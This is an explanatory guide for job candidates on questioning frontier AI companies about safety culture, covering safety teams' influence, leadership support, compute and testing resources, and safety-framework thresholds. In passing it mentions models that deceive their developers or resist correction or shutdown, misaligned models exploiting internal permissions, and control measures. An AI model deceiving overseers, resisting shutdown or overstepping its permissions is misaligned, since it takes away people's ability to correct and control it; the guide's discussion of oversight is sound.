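# How to ask about safety culture when interviewing at a frontier AI company

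## Why ask about safety before taking the job

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 careers page from 80,000 Hours, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI often think about joining one. These companies employ many of the people who study how to make such models safe, but they are also building the systems that might cause the harm, so a new employee can make things better or worse. Much depends on facts that job advertisements leave out, such as whether anyone acts on the warnings of the safety team (a group whose main job is to reduce severe risks from the company's models). A job interview is one of the few chances an outsider gets to ask employees about these facts.

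People deciding whether to take such a job often start with *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good. Its recommendation, first published in June 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024, is "it's complicated": such a job may be the best thing some readers could do, but some of the jobs may be extremely harmful.

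### What safety culture is

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People used the term for some years without agreeing on its meaning. In IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. In the foreword to a later INSAG report, IAEA (2002), the agency's director general wrote that the concept had become vital to discussions of safety in many industries. The agency's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear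 plants.

An AI company's safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how it treats safety when safety conflicts with speed, cost or revenue. A company whose staff sincerely worry about safety can still have a poor safety culture if it sets those worries aside every time a launch date approaches. INSAG expected a nuclear plant's policy to make clear that safety overrides production schedules if necessary, and expected managers not to reward output alone.

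INSAG also recognised that safety culture is hard to ask about, because attitudes are invisible and everyone who reads a list of good practices is likely to answer, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for visible signs of those attitudes. Its appendix includes specific questions, such as whether anyone can identify a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion. INSAG meant these questions for organisations examining themselves, so a job candidate would be putting them to a new use.

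The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. INSAG's scheme put legislation at the top, a regulator below it and the operator's own culture below that. But Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at the funder Coefficient Giving, said in a 2026 interview on 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* page that for advanced AI "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". If he is right, safety depends more on companies' own habits in AI than it does in nuclear power.

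### How the jobs differ

The main argument against joining a leading AI company is that the work would leave everybody less time to prepare for highly powerful general AI, which would bring serious risks. These companies aim to build it, they might succeed fairly soon, and competition pushes them to go as fast as they can. The overwhelming majority of their jobs help them go faster, either directly through research or indirectly through work such as sales and fundraising. Reducing the time to prepare is therefore a large effect of taking one of these jobs, and perhaps the main effect. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful, though not decisive in every case. It says, for example, that going slowly now might let computing hardware accumulate and make later progress more sudden, and that an unusually responsible company might do some good by staying ahead of careless ones.

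It gives less weight to the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway. An offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, the candidate might do more harm than the runner-up would.

80,000 Hours lists four kinds of jobs that address the risks directly: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, designing a company's policies for releasing models safely, and information security, which includes protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. People in these jobs get access to stronger models and more compute (the computing capacity used to train, run and study models) than they would have outside the company. The organisation advises readers to avoid capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful, and business jobs in product, marketing,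 communications and human resources, unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

The line between the two groups is blurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to control models and also made them far more useful. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that safety work that does not improve capabilities at all is probably bad safety work, because the point of the field is to get models to do what people want. Nanda still distinguishes work that helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general from work that does not, but a candidate can't tell from a job title which kind a role involves.

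The advice has also become stricter since 2024, when 80,000 Hours thought that scaling up models did the most to speed up progress and that fine-tuning and applications did less. In 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, urged staff at these companies to reassess their roles. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he thinks that helping with capabilities looks worse than before, especially if it leads AI systems to take over AI research sooner, and that purely commercial work needs less and less help.

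### How the companies differ

80,000 Hours says a job's effect may depend heavily on how responsible the employer is, and it tells readers to "investigate for yourself". They need to because its own assessments are from 2024 and have become dated. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were the leading companies at the time. All but Meta had expressed concern about catastrophic risks, adopted policies against them and set up safety teams. AI Lab Watch, a site that compares companies' conduct on safety, scored Anthropic highest, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. Most of the specific worries were about OpenAI. Its board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and its "superalignment" safety team lost several senior people in 2024 after reportedly not getting the compute the company had promised it.

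By late 2026, each of the big three had drawn criticism. Wiblin, in another piece on the 80,000 Hours page, criticised Anthropic for pushing a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous training, OpenAI for firing three safety researchers on evidence "somewhere between weak and nonexistent", and Google DeepMind for contracts that forbid staff for life from criticising anything Google does. These are one critic's descriptions, and the companies would no doubt give different accounts, but they are still a good reason not to choose an employer from a two-year-old ranking.

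### Four things to find out

The review doesn't list interview questions. The four subjects here (influence, leadership support, resources and red lines) are derived from its criteria and are not 80,000 Hours' own list.

Influence comes first because 80,000 Hours puts so much weight on trust in a company's structures. A candidate who asks about it learns whether a safety team's findings can change a decision or only inform one. Leadership support affects whether that influence will last. A company's compromises follow the views of the people at the top, and a team with a sympathetic executive this year may lose that executive next year. Resources are informative because they cost money. 80,000 Hours recommends looking at big expenditures and other costly investments rather than statements, and a safety team's actual staff and compute are expenditures of that kind.

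A red line is a condition, set in advance, under which a company will stop or refuse something, or an employee will object or leave. 80,000 Hours co-founder Ben Todd gave advice on both kinds in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He wants people to stop judging companies by "good vibes" and look at whether they made the hard choice in specific decisions and followed through on their commitments. He also suggests that candidates write down commitments of the form "if this happens, I will do that" and share them with friends who will speak up when standards slip.

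INSAG's requirements for a nuclear operator overlap with much of this list. They include clear lines of authority, visible commitment from senior managers, adequate resources, and a policy that puts safety above production when the two conflict. INSAG wrote them for reactors, so the overlap is some evidence that the four subjects are not just a reaction to OpenAI's troubles in 2024.

### When an answer can change the decision

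Questions are only worth asking if some possible answer would make the candidate act differently. A rough formula helps to see when that is so. Let *p* be the probability that the company acts on safety concerns when doing so is expensive. Let *B* be the good the job does if the company acts on them, *b* the good it does if the company doesn't, *C* the harm the job does by speeding up AI, and *A* the good the candidate would do in the best job elsewhere. Joining is better when

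*pB* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *C* > *A*

which, as long as *B* is bigger than *b*, means when *p* is above (*A* + *C* − *b*)/(*B* − *b*). Here are three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | *B* | *b* | *C* | *A* | Join if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that the company must adopt for it to help | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 44% |
| Securing model weights | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Join at any *p* |
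| The same safety research, for someone who thinks speeding up AI is very harmful | 10 | 1 | 12 | 3 | Join at no *p* |

Interview answers mostly shift *p*. In the first case, they can decide whether to take the job, at least for a candidate who starts with *p* near 44%. In the second, they matter little, because a stolen model is dangerous whether or not the company that trained it was careful. 80,000 Hours draws the same contrast, guessing that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, and that working in communications "very much isn't". For a communications job, *b* may well be negative, since good publicity for a reckless company does harm, in which case *p* matters a great deal.

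Many safety jobs look more like the first case than the second. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a move to a role helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Such work does good only if the company trains its models accordingly and keeps doing so when it becomes inconvenient.

It makes sense to ask about safety before taking the job partly because leaving is harder than declining. Pay at these companies is high and often rewards people for staying, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should. Employees' views also drift. Todd warned on The Cognitive Revolution that people become more similar to those they work with, which makes it important to pick the right culture in the first place. Some people do leave. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic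 in September 2026, but by then he had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

The job can also change before it starts. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. An applicant who agrees may end up in a role much worse than those in the second row of the table.

### The objection that nobody should join

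Some people who worry about AI think the important question is whether a company would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop building stronger models until it understood why. They say no major company would. If they are right, it makes little difference whom the safety team reports to or how much compute it has, because the company will keep building them anyway. They also say that safety work inside the companies makes the next product more useful and gives everyone an excuse to continue.

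A related complaint concerns the people giving the advice. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement, which 80,000 Hours grew out of, has become too close to AI companies. According to a footnote in the review, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't make the reasoning wrong.

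AI companies have a mixed record on stopping when a model looks dangerous, and on balance it supports the critics. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training project in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was alarmingly good at hacking. So a company can stop, at least for a while, but OpenAI then released Astra even though tests could not show that it was safe.

The usual reply accepts much of the objection but denies that it applies to every job. 80,000 Hours thinks people in roles focused on the risks can reduce them even if their employer is making things more dangerous overall. Todd made a similar case on The Cognitive Revolution. He argued that safety research does sometimes speed up AI, and the question is whether the benefit outweighs that harm. It would also be frightening if nobody at the top companies worried about safety, and the first few people who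 do at a careless company can make the easy improvements. Todd traces much of the disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who expect one and see no hope in alignment research conclude that only an indefinite pause would be enough. They are in the third row of the table, and no interview answer should change their minds.

The reply seems right, but only for some jobs. It works well for security, and it works for safety research only to the extent that the company uses the results. It doesn't apply to sales or communications jobs. It also doesn't suit every applicant, because Todd thinks most people can't keep working at a company whose mission they reject and tend to quit within a couple of years. Todd would want anyone who does join to have a concrete plan and a reason why it has to happen inside the company. Todd would also want them to be a little suspicious if they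 have concluded that the most useful job in the world is also a famous and very well-paid one.

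## Questions about the team's influence and its leadership's support

Safety research inside a company does most of its good when the company uses it, so a candidate needs to find out who makes the decisions and how the safety team influences them. Much of what insiders have said publicly about this comes from Google DeepMind, but the questions apply to any frontier AI company.

### How a safety team changes a decision

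Neel Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an insider's account in September 2025, first describing how large organisations make decisions. Once a company has more than about a thousand people, nobody can follow everything, so its leaders delegate decisions. Some staff are responsible for protecting particular things the company cares about, and busy decision makers rely on advisers. If people disagree about something important, the disagreement goes up through managers until it reaches someone who can settle it.

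Nanda now thinks he was very wrong to assume that a company would already be doing anything that made money and would block anything that didn't, leaving a safety team with little to do. Companies generally don't employ people to look across the whole business for missed improvements, least of all in safety. Many of these improvements have no opponents, but they happen very late or never unless the safety team makes them happen.

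At Google DeepMind, a few senior safety people deal with the rest of the company. The others mostly support them by showing that a technique works, making it more efficient, checking it for side effects, or building it. Building it helps because a decision maker will more readily accept finished code than assign an engineer to write it. A junior researcher's influence therefore depends a lot on who those few senior people are.

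According to Nanda, four factors determine whether a safety technique, such as a monitor meant to catch users attempting cybercrime, gets into a frontier model.

- **Effectiveness.** It has to solve the problem, and the company has to care about the problem.
- **Side effects.** It must rarely go off on ordinary traffic, which academic papers often fail to check. If a product handled 100 million harmless requests a day (an invented figure), a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block 100,000 of them.
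- **Running cost.** Adding some new training examples costs almost nothing. Running a second large model on every request is expensive.
- **Implementation cost.** A separate program that only reads the model's output is fairly easy to add. A method that changes the model's internal calculations may need very little computing, but engineers would have to alter finely tuned code that many other teams share, and any of those teams might object.

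Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, described the same problem from a more senior position. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, he said that Gemini, the company's main model, has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. The company can therefore do only a few things for safety at a time. He suggests that outsiders think of the company as apathetic rather than hostile, and show it exactly what to do and why this won't hurt anything else. If he is right, "we couldn't fit it in" will often be an honest answer, and the candidate should then ask which safety measures the company did fit in.

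A team's freedom to choose its own research is weak evidence of influence. Nanda says his team has plenty of that freedom, but that getting a technique into a released model is much harder than deciding to work on one. In his summary of the Shah interview, Wiblin also identifies the bottleneck as implementation rather than ideas.

### Four degrees of influence

It helps to distinguish four things that people might mean when they say a safety team has influence:

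- **Research.** The team studies models and shares its findings, and nobody has to respond.
- **Advice.** Decision makers hear the team's recommendation before they decide, and they can reject it.
- **Sign-off.** A launch needs the team's approval, but a named executive can overrule a refusal.
- **Blocking.** The launch can't go ahead while the team objects, even if the chief executive wants it to.

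You can distinguish these roles fairly well by asking, "Suppose that a week before a launch, your team concludes that the model is too dangerous to release, and the head of product disagrees. What happens next?" Someone whose team only does research will talk about writing up the result. Someone whose team advises will describe a meeting and say who decides afterward. If the team signs off on launches, the answer should include who can overrule it and how. Someone whose team can block launches will say that the launch stops.

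Wiblin asked Shah almost this question when he asked whether Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule the whole team. Shah answered that the team's role is "advisory" and that Pichai's decision would be the one that mattered. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she raises it one level higher and recommends against the launch.

Shah also objected to the question because it treats the team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information, which is reasonable when colleagues mostly agree. But the candidate is asking about the times when they don't, and then giving information works only if it persuades Dragan and the people above her. This is still a good answer to get in an interview, because Shah names people and admits that the team can't stop a launch.

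A trusted adviser may also achieve more than a team with a veto it never dares to use. Nanda thinks decision makers will listen to a real warning only if the safety team is also willing to call out scaremongering, and he says Shah has earned a lot of influence this way.

Influence can differ from one risk to another. Shah said that before any launch, Google DeepMind tests whether the model will do things like help write a suicide note or incite violence, and that it won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. So a test can stop a launch there, even though Shah's team can only advise. Candidates should ask about the risk they would work on and who sets the passing score.

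A safety team's influence can also differ from one decision to another. The team might be able to block a public launch but have no say over internal use. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, argues in *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025) that the moment before public release isn't necessarily the best time to intervene. Her reasons are that a finished model can already be stolen or misused, and that a company that has spent a fortune on it will find it hard not to use it. Shah also expects a misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) to cause trouble more easily inside the company, where it has more permissions.

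### Six questions about influence

The answers below are invented examples of what to listen for.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the last launch your team changed or delayed? | A particular release, the problem, and what changed, even if it was small | "Safety is part of everything we launch." | Who opposed the change, and what did it cost them? |
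| What was the last argument your team lost? | A real disagreement, with a fair account of why the other side won | "We're all on the same page here." | What did you do afterwards? |
| Who can overrule your team? | A name or job title, and the steps in between | "We work by consensus." | When did that last happen, and did anyone write down the reasons? |
| Which of your methods run in released models? | A monitor, dataset or test, and where it is used | A list of papers | Which one did you most want to get in but couldn't, and why? |
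| When does your team first get to test a new model? | During training, with time to repeat the tests | "Shortly before launch." | Can staff start using the model before you've finished? |
| Which senior people argue for your team, and what if they leave? | Several people, and procedures that don't depend on them | "Our chief executive really cares about this." | What changed the last time one of them moved? |

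The question about an argument the team lost is probably the most revealing. Any team that asks for a lot will sometimes be refused. If the person answering can't think of an example, the team may be asking for very little, or the person may be too far from the decisions to know, or may not feel free to say. None of these explanations is reassuring, though only the first is about the team's influence.

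A team that has never delayed a launch may still have influence. Nanda would count a last-minute crisis as a failure by the safety team, because fixes made while a problem is holding up a launch are often shallower than those prepared early. He gave the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, prompting a lot of interest in preparing safeguards before a model reached the level that could actually be dangerous. So someone who says "we've never had to delay one" should be able to describe a problem the team caught early and what the company did about it. But Shah said that launch schedules create pressure to test quickly, and that his team can push back and get more time, though not an unlimited amount. A candidate could ask how much extra time the team last requested and how much it got.

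The four costs make a good follow-up to the question about released models. "It set off too many false alarms" and "it would have slowed every response" are ordinary engineering reasons. It is more worrying if the company rejected a method that worked, was cheap and had no obvious side effects. The people answering can't always name the product or the method, but most should be able to describe the disagreement without confidential details.

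### What "leadership support" could mean

Leadership support is harder to ask about, because nearly every company will claim it. In the latest hiring post for Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that the team has "significant leadership support", that Google is interested in being responsible, and that the team's work sets the bar higher than it would otherwise be. These claims may all be true, but applicants can't check them as stated.

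Shah offered more evidence in an earlier Google DeepMind hiring post, published in early 2025, which answered candidates' common reservations. On whether the company takes AGI safety seriously, he replied that its founders were already interested in the subject in 2010, when this was bad for their reputations, and that the company has had a safety team since 2016 and has kept supporting its growth. He also pointed to Google's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Many people outside DeepMind had to agree to publish it, and he argued that they would have ignored the team if the company weren't serious.

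The point about the framework is the best of these, because it concerns people who had no particular reason to care about AGI safety. The founders' views in 2010 are much weaker evidence of what Google's executives will do now. Shah himself conceded that not everyone with a say takes AGI safety seriously and that more urgent business can push it aside. For him the open question is how much this matters in practice, and candidates can ask about that:

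- *"Which rule or practice at Google is stricter because of your team?"* If the team really does raise the bar, its members should have an example.
- *"Which of your goals for 2025 did you miss, and why?"* Shah listed six in the earlier post and guessed that the team would achieve four or five. They included publishing a roadmap for AGI safety, which it has done, and having safeguards based on a model's internal workings ready to deploy. If the team missed a goal because the research failed, that says little about its leaders. It is different if the team had a method ready and nobody would take it.
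- *"How often did you escalate a decision last year, and how often did you get your way?"* Shah admitted that bureaucracy sometimes blocks things for silly reasons, and said that the team escalates when it matters.
- *"Which of your control measures does the company depend on today?"* Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned. Farquhar and Shah expect safety to depend on these measures in the near future, so a candidate can ask whether the company would hold back a model if they weren't ready.

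Candidates should also check who leads the team now. In early 2025 Dragan was one of its leaders, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor. By that December Dragan had moved from head of safety to joint head of Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves. Shah described this as a position of considerable power, and having an ally there probably helps the team. But Dragan presumably also has to get models finished on time, so a candidate could ask what happened the last time a deadline conflicted with safety. Farquhar and Shah don't name an executive sponsor, so a candidate could ask about that too.

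In the 2026 post, the authors also admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to opportunities with present ones. They prefer producing evidence to advocacy, and want applicants who are broadly enthusiastic about that approach. Someone who wants to spend the job campaigning inside the company for a slower pace would probably be unhappy on this team, however much the company's leaders support it.

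### Can technical staff steer a large company?

Barnes doubts that people with technical backgrounds can do much to steer these companies. According to Wiblin, who described her view to Nanda, many of them take jobs hoping to influence major decisions, but that requires different skills, because somebody has to talk to everyone involved and build agreement. Researchers spend most of their time on research and may not be good at office politics.

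Nanda agreed that there is "some truth to that". He said that joining a frontier AI company just because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing in general, but that it is much better to have a plan, such as becoming very good at navigating the organisation or becoming a widely respected technical expert. He said that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do neither, and instead do good research and engineering for the few senior people who push for safer changes.

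This answers part of the objection. It shows how a researcher can have influence without being good at office politics, but the researcher then depends on senior people who are. If those people lose their standing or leave, good research may go unused. What the researchers work on matters too. Barnes told 80,000 Hours in her own interview that company researchers are under pressure to do whatever will unblock the next model, instead of the research that matters most in the longer run. A candidate could ask what the team stopped working on before the last launch.

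In its review, 80,000 Hours takes a view closer to Barnes's. It says that the chance to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. It adds that criticism usually carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer, so employees should spend almost all their time doing their own jobs well. A new researcher should therefore ask mainly about the influence of the people they would support, and expect to have little influence themselves at first.

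### When low influence is a reason to decline

The job may still be worth taking even if the answers suggest that nobody has to act on the team's research. Critics have complained that the 80,000 Hours job board advertises work at companies they consider reckless. After the departures from OpenAI's safety team in 2024, 80,000 Hours kept only its OpenAI listings for security and direct safety jobs. The head of the job board argued that a listing doesn't endorse the employer, and that some of the safety jobs could still be very good opportunities, even if the people in them had little political power, their work came second to capabilities work, and similar jobs elsewhere were better.

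Critics reply that safety staff often end up improving the company's products and making the company look respectable.

Each side is right in some cases, depending on where the job's benefit comes from. In the formula from the previous section, low influence means a low *p*, the probability that the company acts on safety concerns when doing so is expensive. This matters little if *b*, the good the job does anyway, is high. It can be high when the team publishes its research. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that published work from one company may improve safety at all of them. But Barnes mentioned barriers to publishing at these companies, and described communications staff asking whether a post could sound more optimistic. So the candidate should ask how much of its work the team published last year, and whether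 anyone outside the team changed the conclusions.

If the work's benefit depends on the company adopting it, and nobody on the team can name anything the company has adopted, that is a good reason to decline the job. Much of the advantage of working inside the company is lost, and an independent group would allow more freedom. An exception is someone unusually suited to changing a reluctant company. Nanda thinks such people need initiative, experience of getting things done in organisations, the ability to think independently, and the ability to work happily with colleagues they disagree with about important things. He finds it takes effort to hold very different views from the people around him, and he advises anyone who is no better at it than he is to avoid such companies.

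### Policy, security and product jobs

Policy staff help a company try to influence the rules that will bind it and its competitors. 80,000 Hours thinks they often do useful work but warns about this conflict of interest. A candidate should ask who approves the company's position on a bill, whether the safety team sees it first, and when the company last supported a rule that would have cost it money. The candidate could also ask what happens when the policy team disagrees with the company about a bill.

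Security work depends less on leaders sharing the candidate's worries about AI, but it does require authority over colleagues. A candidate could ask whether the security team can refuse a senior researcher access to model weights, and who grants exceptions. It also makes sense to ask what AI agents can reach, since companies increasingly let them work on internal systems. Shah would like each agent to have its own identity, start with few permissions and justify every extra one it requests. At the time of his interview, Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers for this kind of work.

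Safety teams have to persuade product staff, so a candidate for a product job can ask which safety request the product team last turned down and which of the four costs was the reason. The candidate can also ask what happens to a manager's bonus or promotion when a safety problem makes the team miss a launch date. If the manager loses out, product staff have a reason to keep quiet about problems, whatever the chief executive says about safety.

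## Questions about resources and red lines

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company admitted it had no solution yet and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got that compute.

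By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer defence of its safety record but didn't say how much compute the team had received. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI dissolved the team after the resignations.

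OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, and in February 2026 it broke up its Mission Alignment team, set up in 2024. It still does alignment research. When it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. That is a good argument for working there, but only if the alignment researchers get the compute. Closing a team doesn't prove that the work has stopped, so a candidate should ask where the team's people and budget went.

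### What to ask about resources

Even if OpenAI had kept its superalignment promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise was for a fifth of the compute secured by 2023. Suppose a company had 100 units of compute that year and doubled it every year. A fifth of the 2023 compute would be 20 units, which would be only 2.5% of the 800 units the company had in 2026. A candidate who hears a percentage should therefore ask what it is a percentage of.

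A candidate can ask the same three questions about most resources: who allocates the resource, how much of it arrived last quarter, and what happens when a launch needs it too. Last quarter is recent enough for people to remember and too short a period for them to answer with a long-term plan.

| Resource | Who allocates it? | What arrived last quarter? | What happens when a launch needs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
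| Compute | Who sets your team's share, and how often? | How much did you request, and how much did you get? | Whose jobs stop first, and for how long last time? |
| Staff | Who approves new positions? | How many did you fill, and how many people left? | Who moved to launch work, and have they come back? |
| Unreleased models | Who grants access? | How long after other staff did you get the newest one? | Do you test the final version or an earlier one? |
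| Testing time | Who sets the schedule? | How many working days did you have for the last model? | Which tests did you drop? |
| Freedom to publish | Who has to approve a paper? | How many did you submit, and how many came out? | Can the launch team delay or change one? |

Many employees can't give absolute figures for compute, but they can say their team got "about half of what we asked for" without revealing a secret. An answer about staff should count people who study severe risks separately from people who run routine checks before each launch, since a team can double in size and still do less research.

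Outside evaluators have publicly described facing the same limits on access, time and publishing. METR spent August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but neither asked for nor received the models themselves. One of the most useful dates they got was the day most employees could start using a model, because from then on the model can help build its successor. A candidate can ask for that date too, and compare it with the date the safety team finished its tests.

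Time can be just as scarce. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for its assessment, and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In a forum post, Mahajan criticised Anthropic for skipping labour-intensive biology tests, such as studies of how much the model helps people, for lack of time before releasing Claude Opus 5. Mahajan agreed with the company's conclusion about the risk but thought its reasoning was deeply flawed. The question about dropped tests is meant to uncover cases like this one, where nobody refuses to test but some tests are dropped to meet the launch date.

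Freedom to publish can vary even between two projects at one company. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out sixteen days later, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, so a candidate who asks whether reviewers change a safety team's conclusions should also ask how much of the evidence they remove.

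### Three kinds of red line

Companies set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, and they also refuse some uses of their models regardless of how capable the models are. Employees can have their own conditions for objecting or leaving. A company can abide by its thresholds and still sell to a customer whose plans an employee can't accept, so a candidate should ask about thresholds and refused uses separately.

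A red line is only useful if somebody can tell when the company has crossed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That may be sincere, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, which nobody else can observe. He also promises that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. An employee could check this promise by comparing the date training ended with a record of who used the model and when.

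A clear line can still be too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless, because he thinks the company needs to stop rather than slow down a little. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, says Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its 14-day period an experiment and a small first step, so a candidate could ask what result would make the company lengthen it.

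### Questions about a company's thresholds

Five questions cover most of what a candidate needs to know about a safety framework:

1. *Which threshold did a model last reach?* If the answer is "none", ask which one is closest and how the company would notice.
2. *Who declared it?* There should be a person or committee, and it helps to know whether anyone outside the company agreed.
3. *What changed as a result?* Listen for something that staff now do differently or can no longer do.
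4. *Who can waive the rule or rewrite it?* The power to rewrite matters more, because a company that can change its framework shortly before a launch never has to break it.
5. *What has the company weakened since the first version?* All the leading companies have revised their frameworks, so "nothing" is a poor answer unless the person can defend it.

The third question also applies to safeguards that should already be in place. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests). A candidate could ask who would notice such a gap now, and how soon.

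The fifth question needs some preparation. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that promise and separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company changed the policy again in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions went from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold either stricter or easier to avoid. A good test is to ask whether any model would have reached the old threshold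 but not the new one.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025 and mostly added to it. The February version covered models that deceive their developers, and the September version covered harmful manipulation and models that resist being corrected or shut down. But in the February version, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures.

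All three companies have made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. There is a serious argument for this, since a careful company that stops may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a candidate should still ask, "Which of these commitments would you keep if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards?" The answer shows which commitments are real red lines and which the company would keep only if others did too.

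Anyone preparing these questions can use documents that California requires companies to publish. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains:

- how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and what they do when a model reaches one
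- how they protect model weights and respond to serious safety incidents
- how they use outside evaluators
- how they manage risks from using models internally
- who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the framework.

If a company covered by California's SB 53 materially changes its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Companies send their summaries of risks from internal use to the state, not the public, so internal use is a better interview topic than public releases. The law also lets companies set their own risk thresholds, so a company can comply even if its thresholds are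 weak.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress shows how much the five questions can uncover. One way to reach it is to build a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on this ratio:

acceleration = current pace of progress ÷ pace without much help from AI

Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a ratio of 2, which means two years' progress in one. Automated research, rather than more staff or compute, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

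In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic said the ratio was below 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less confident. It gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. When METR later measured the pace with a composite of many benchmarks, it got about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

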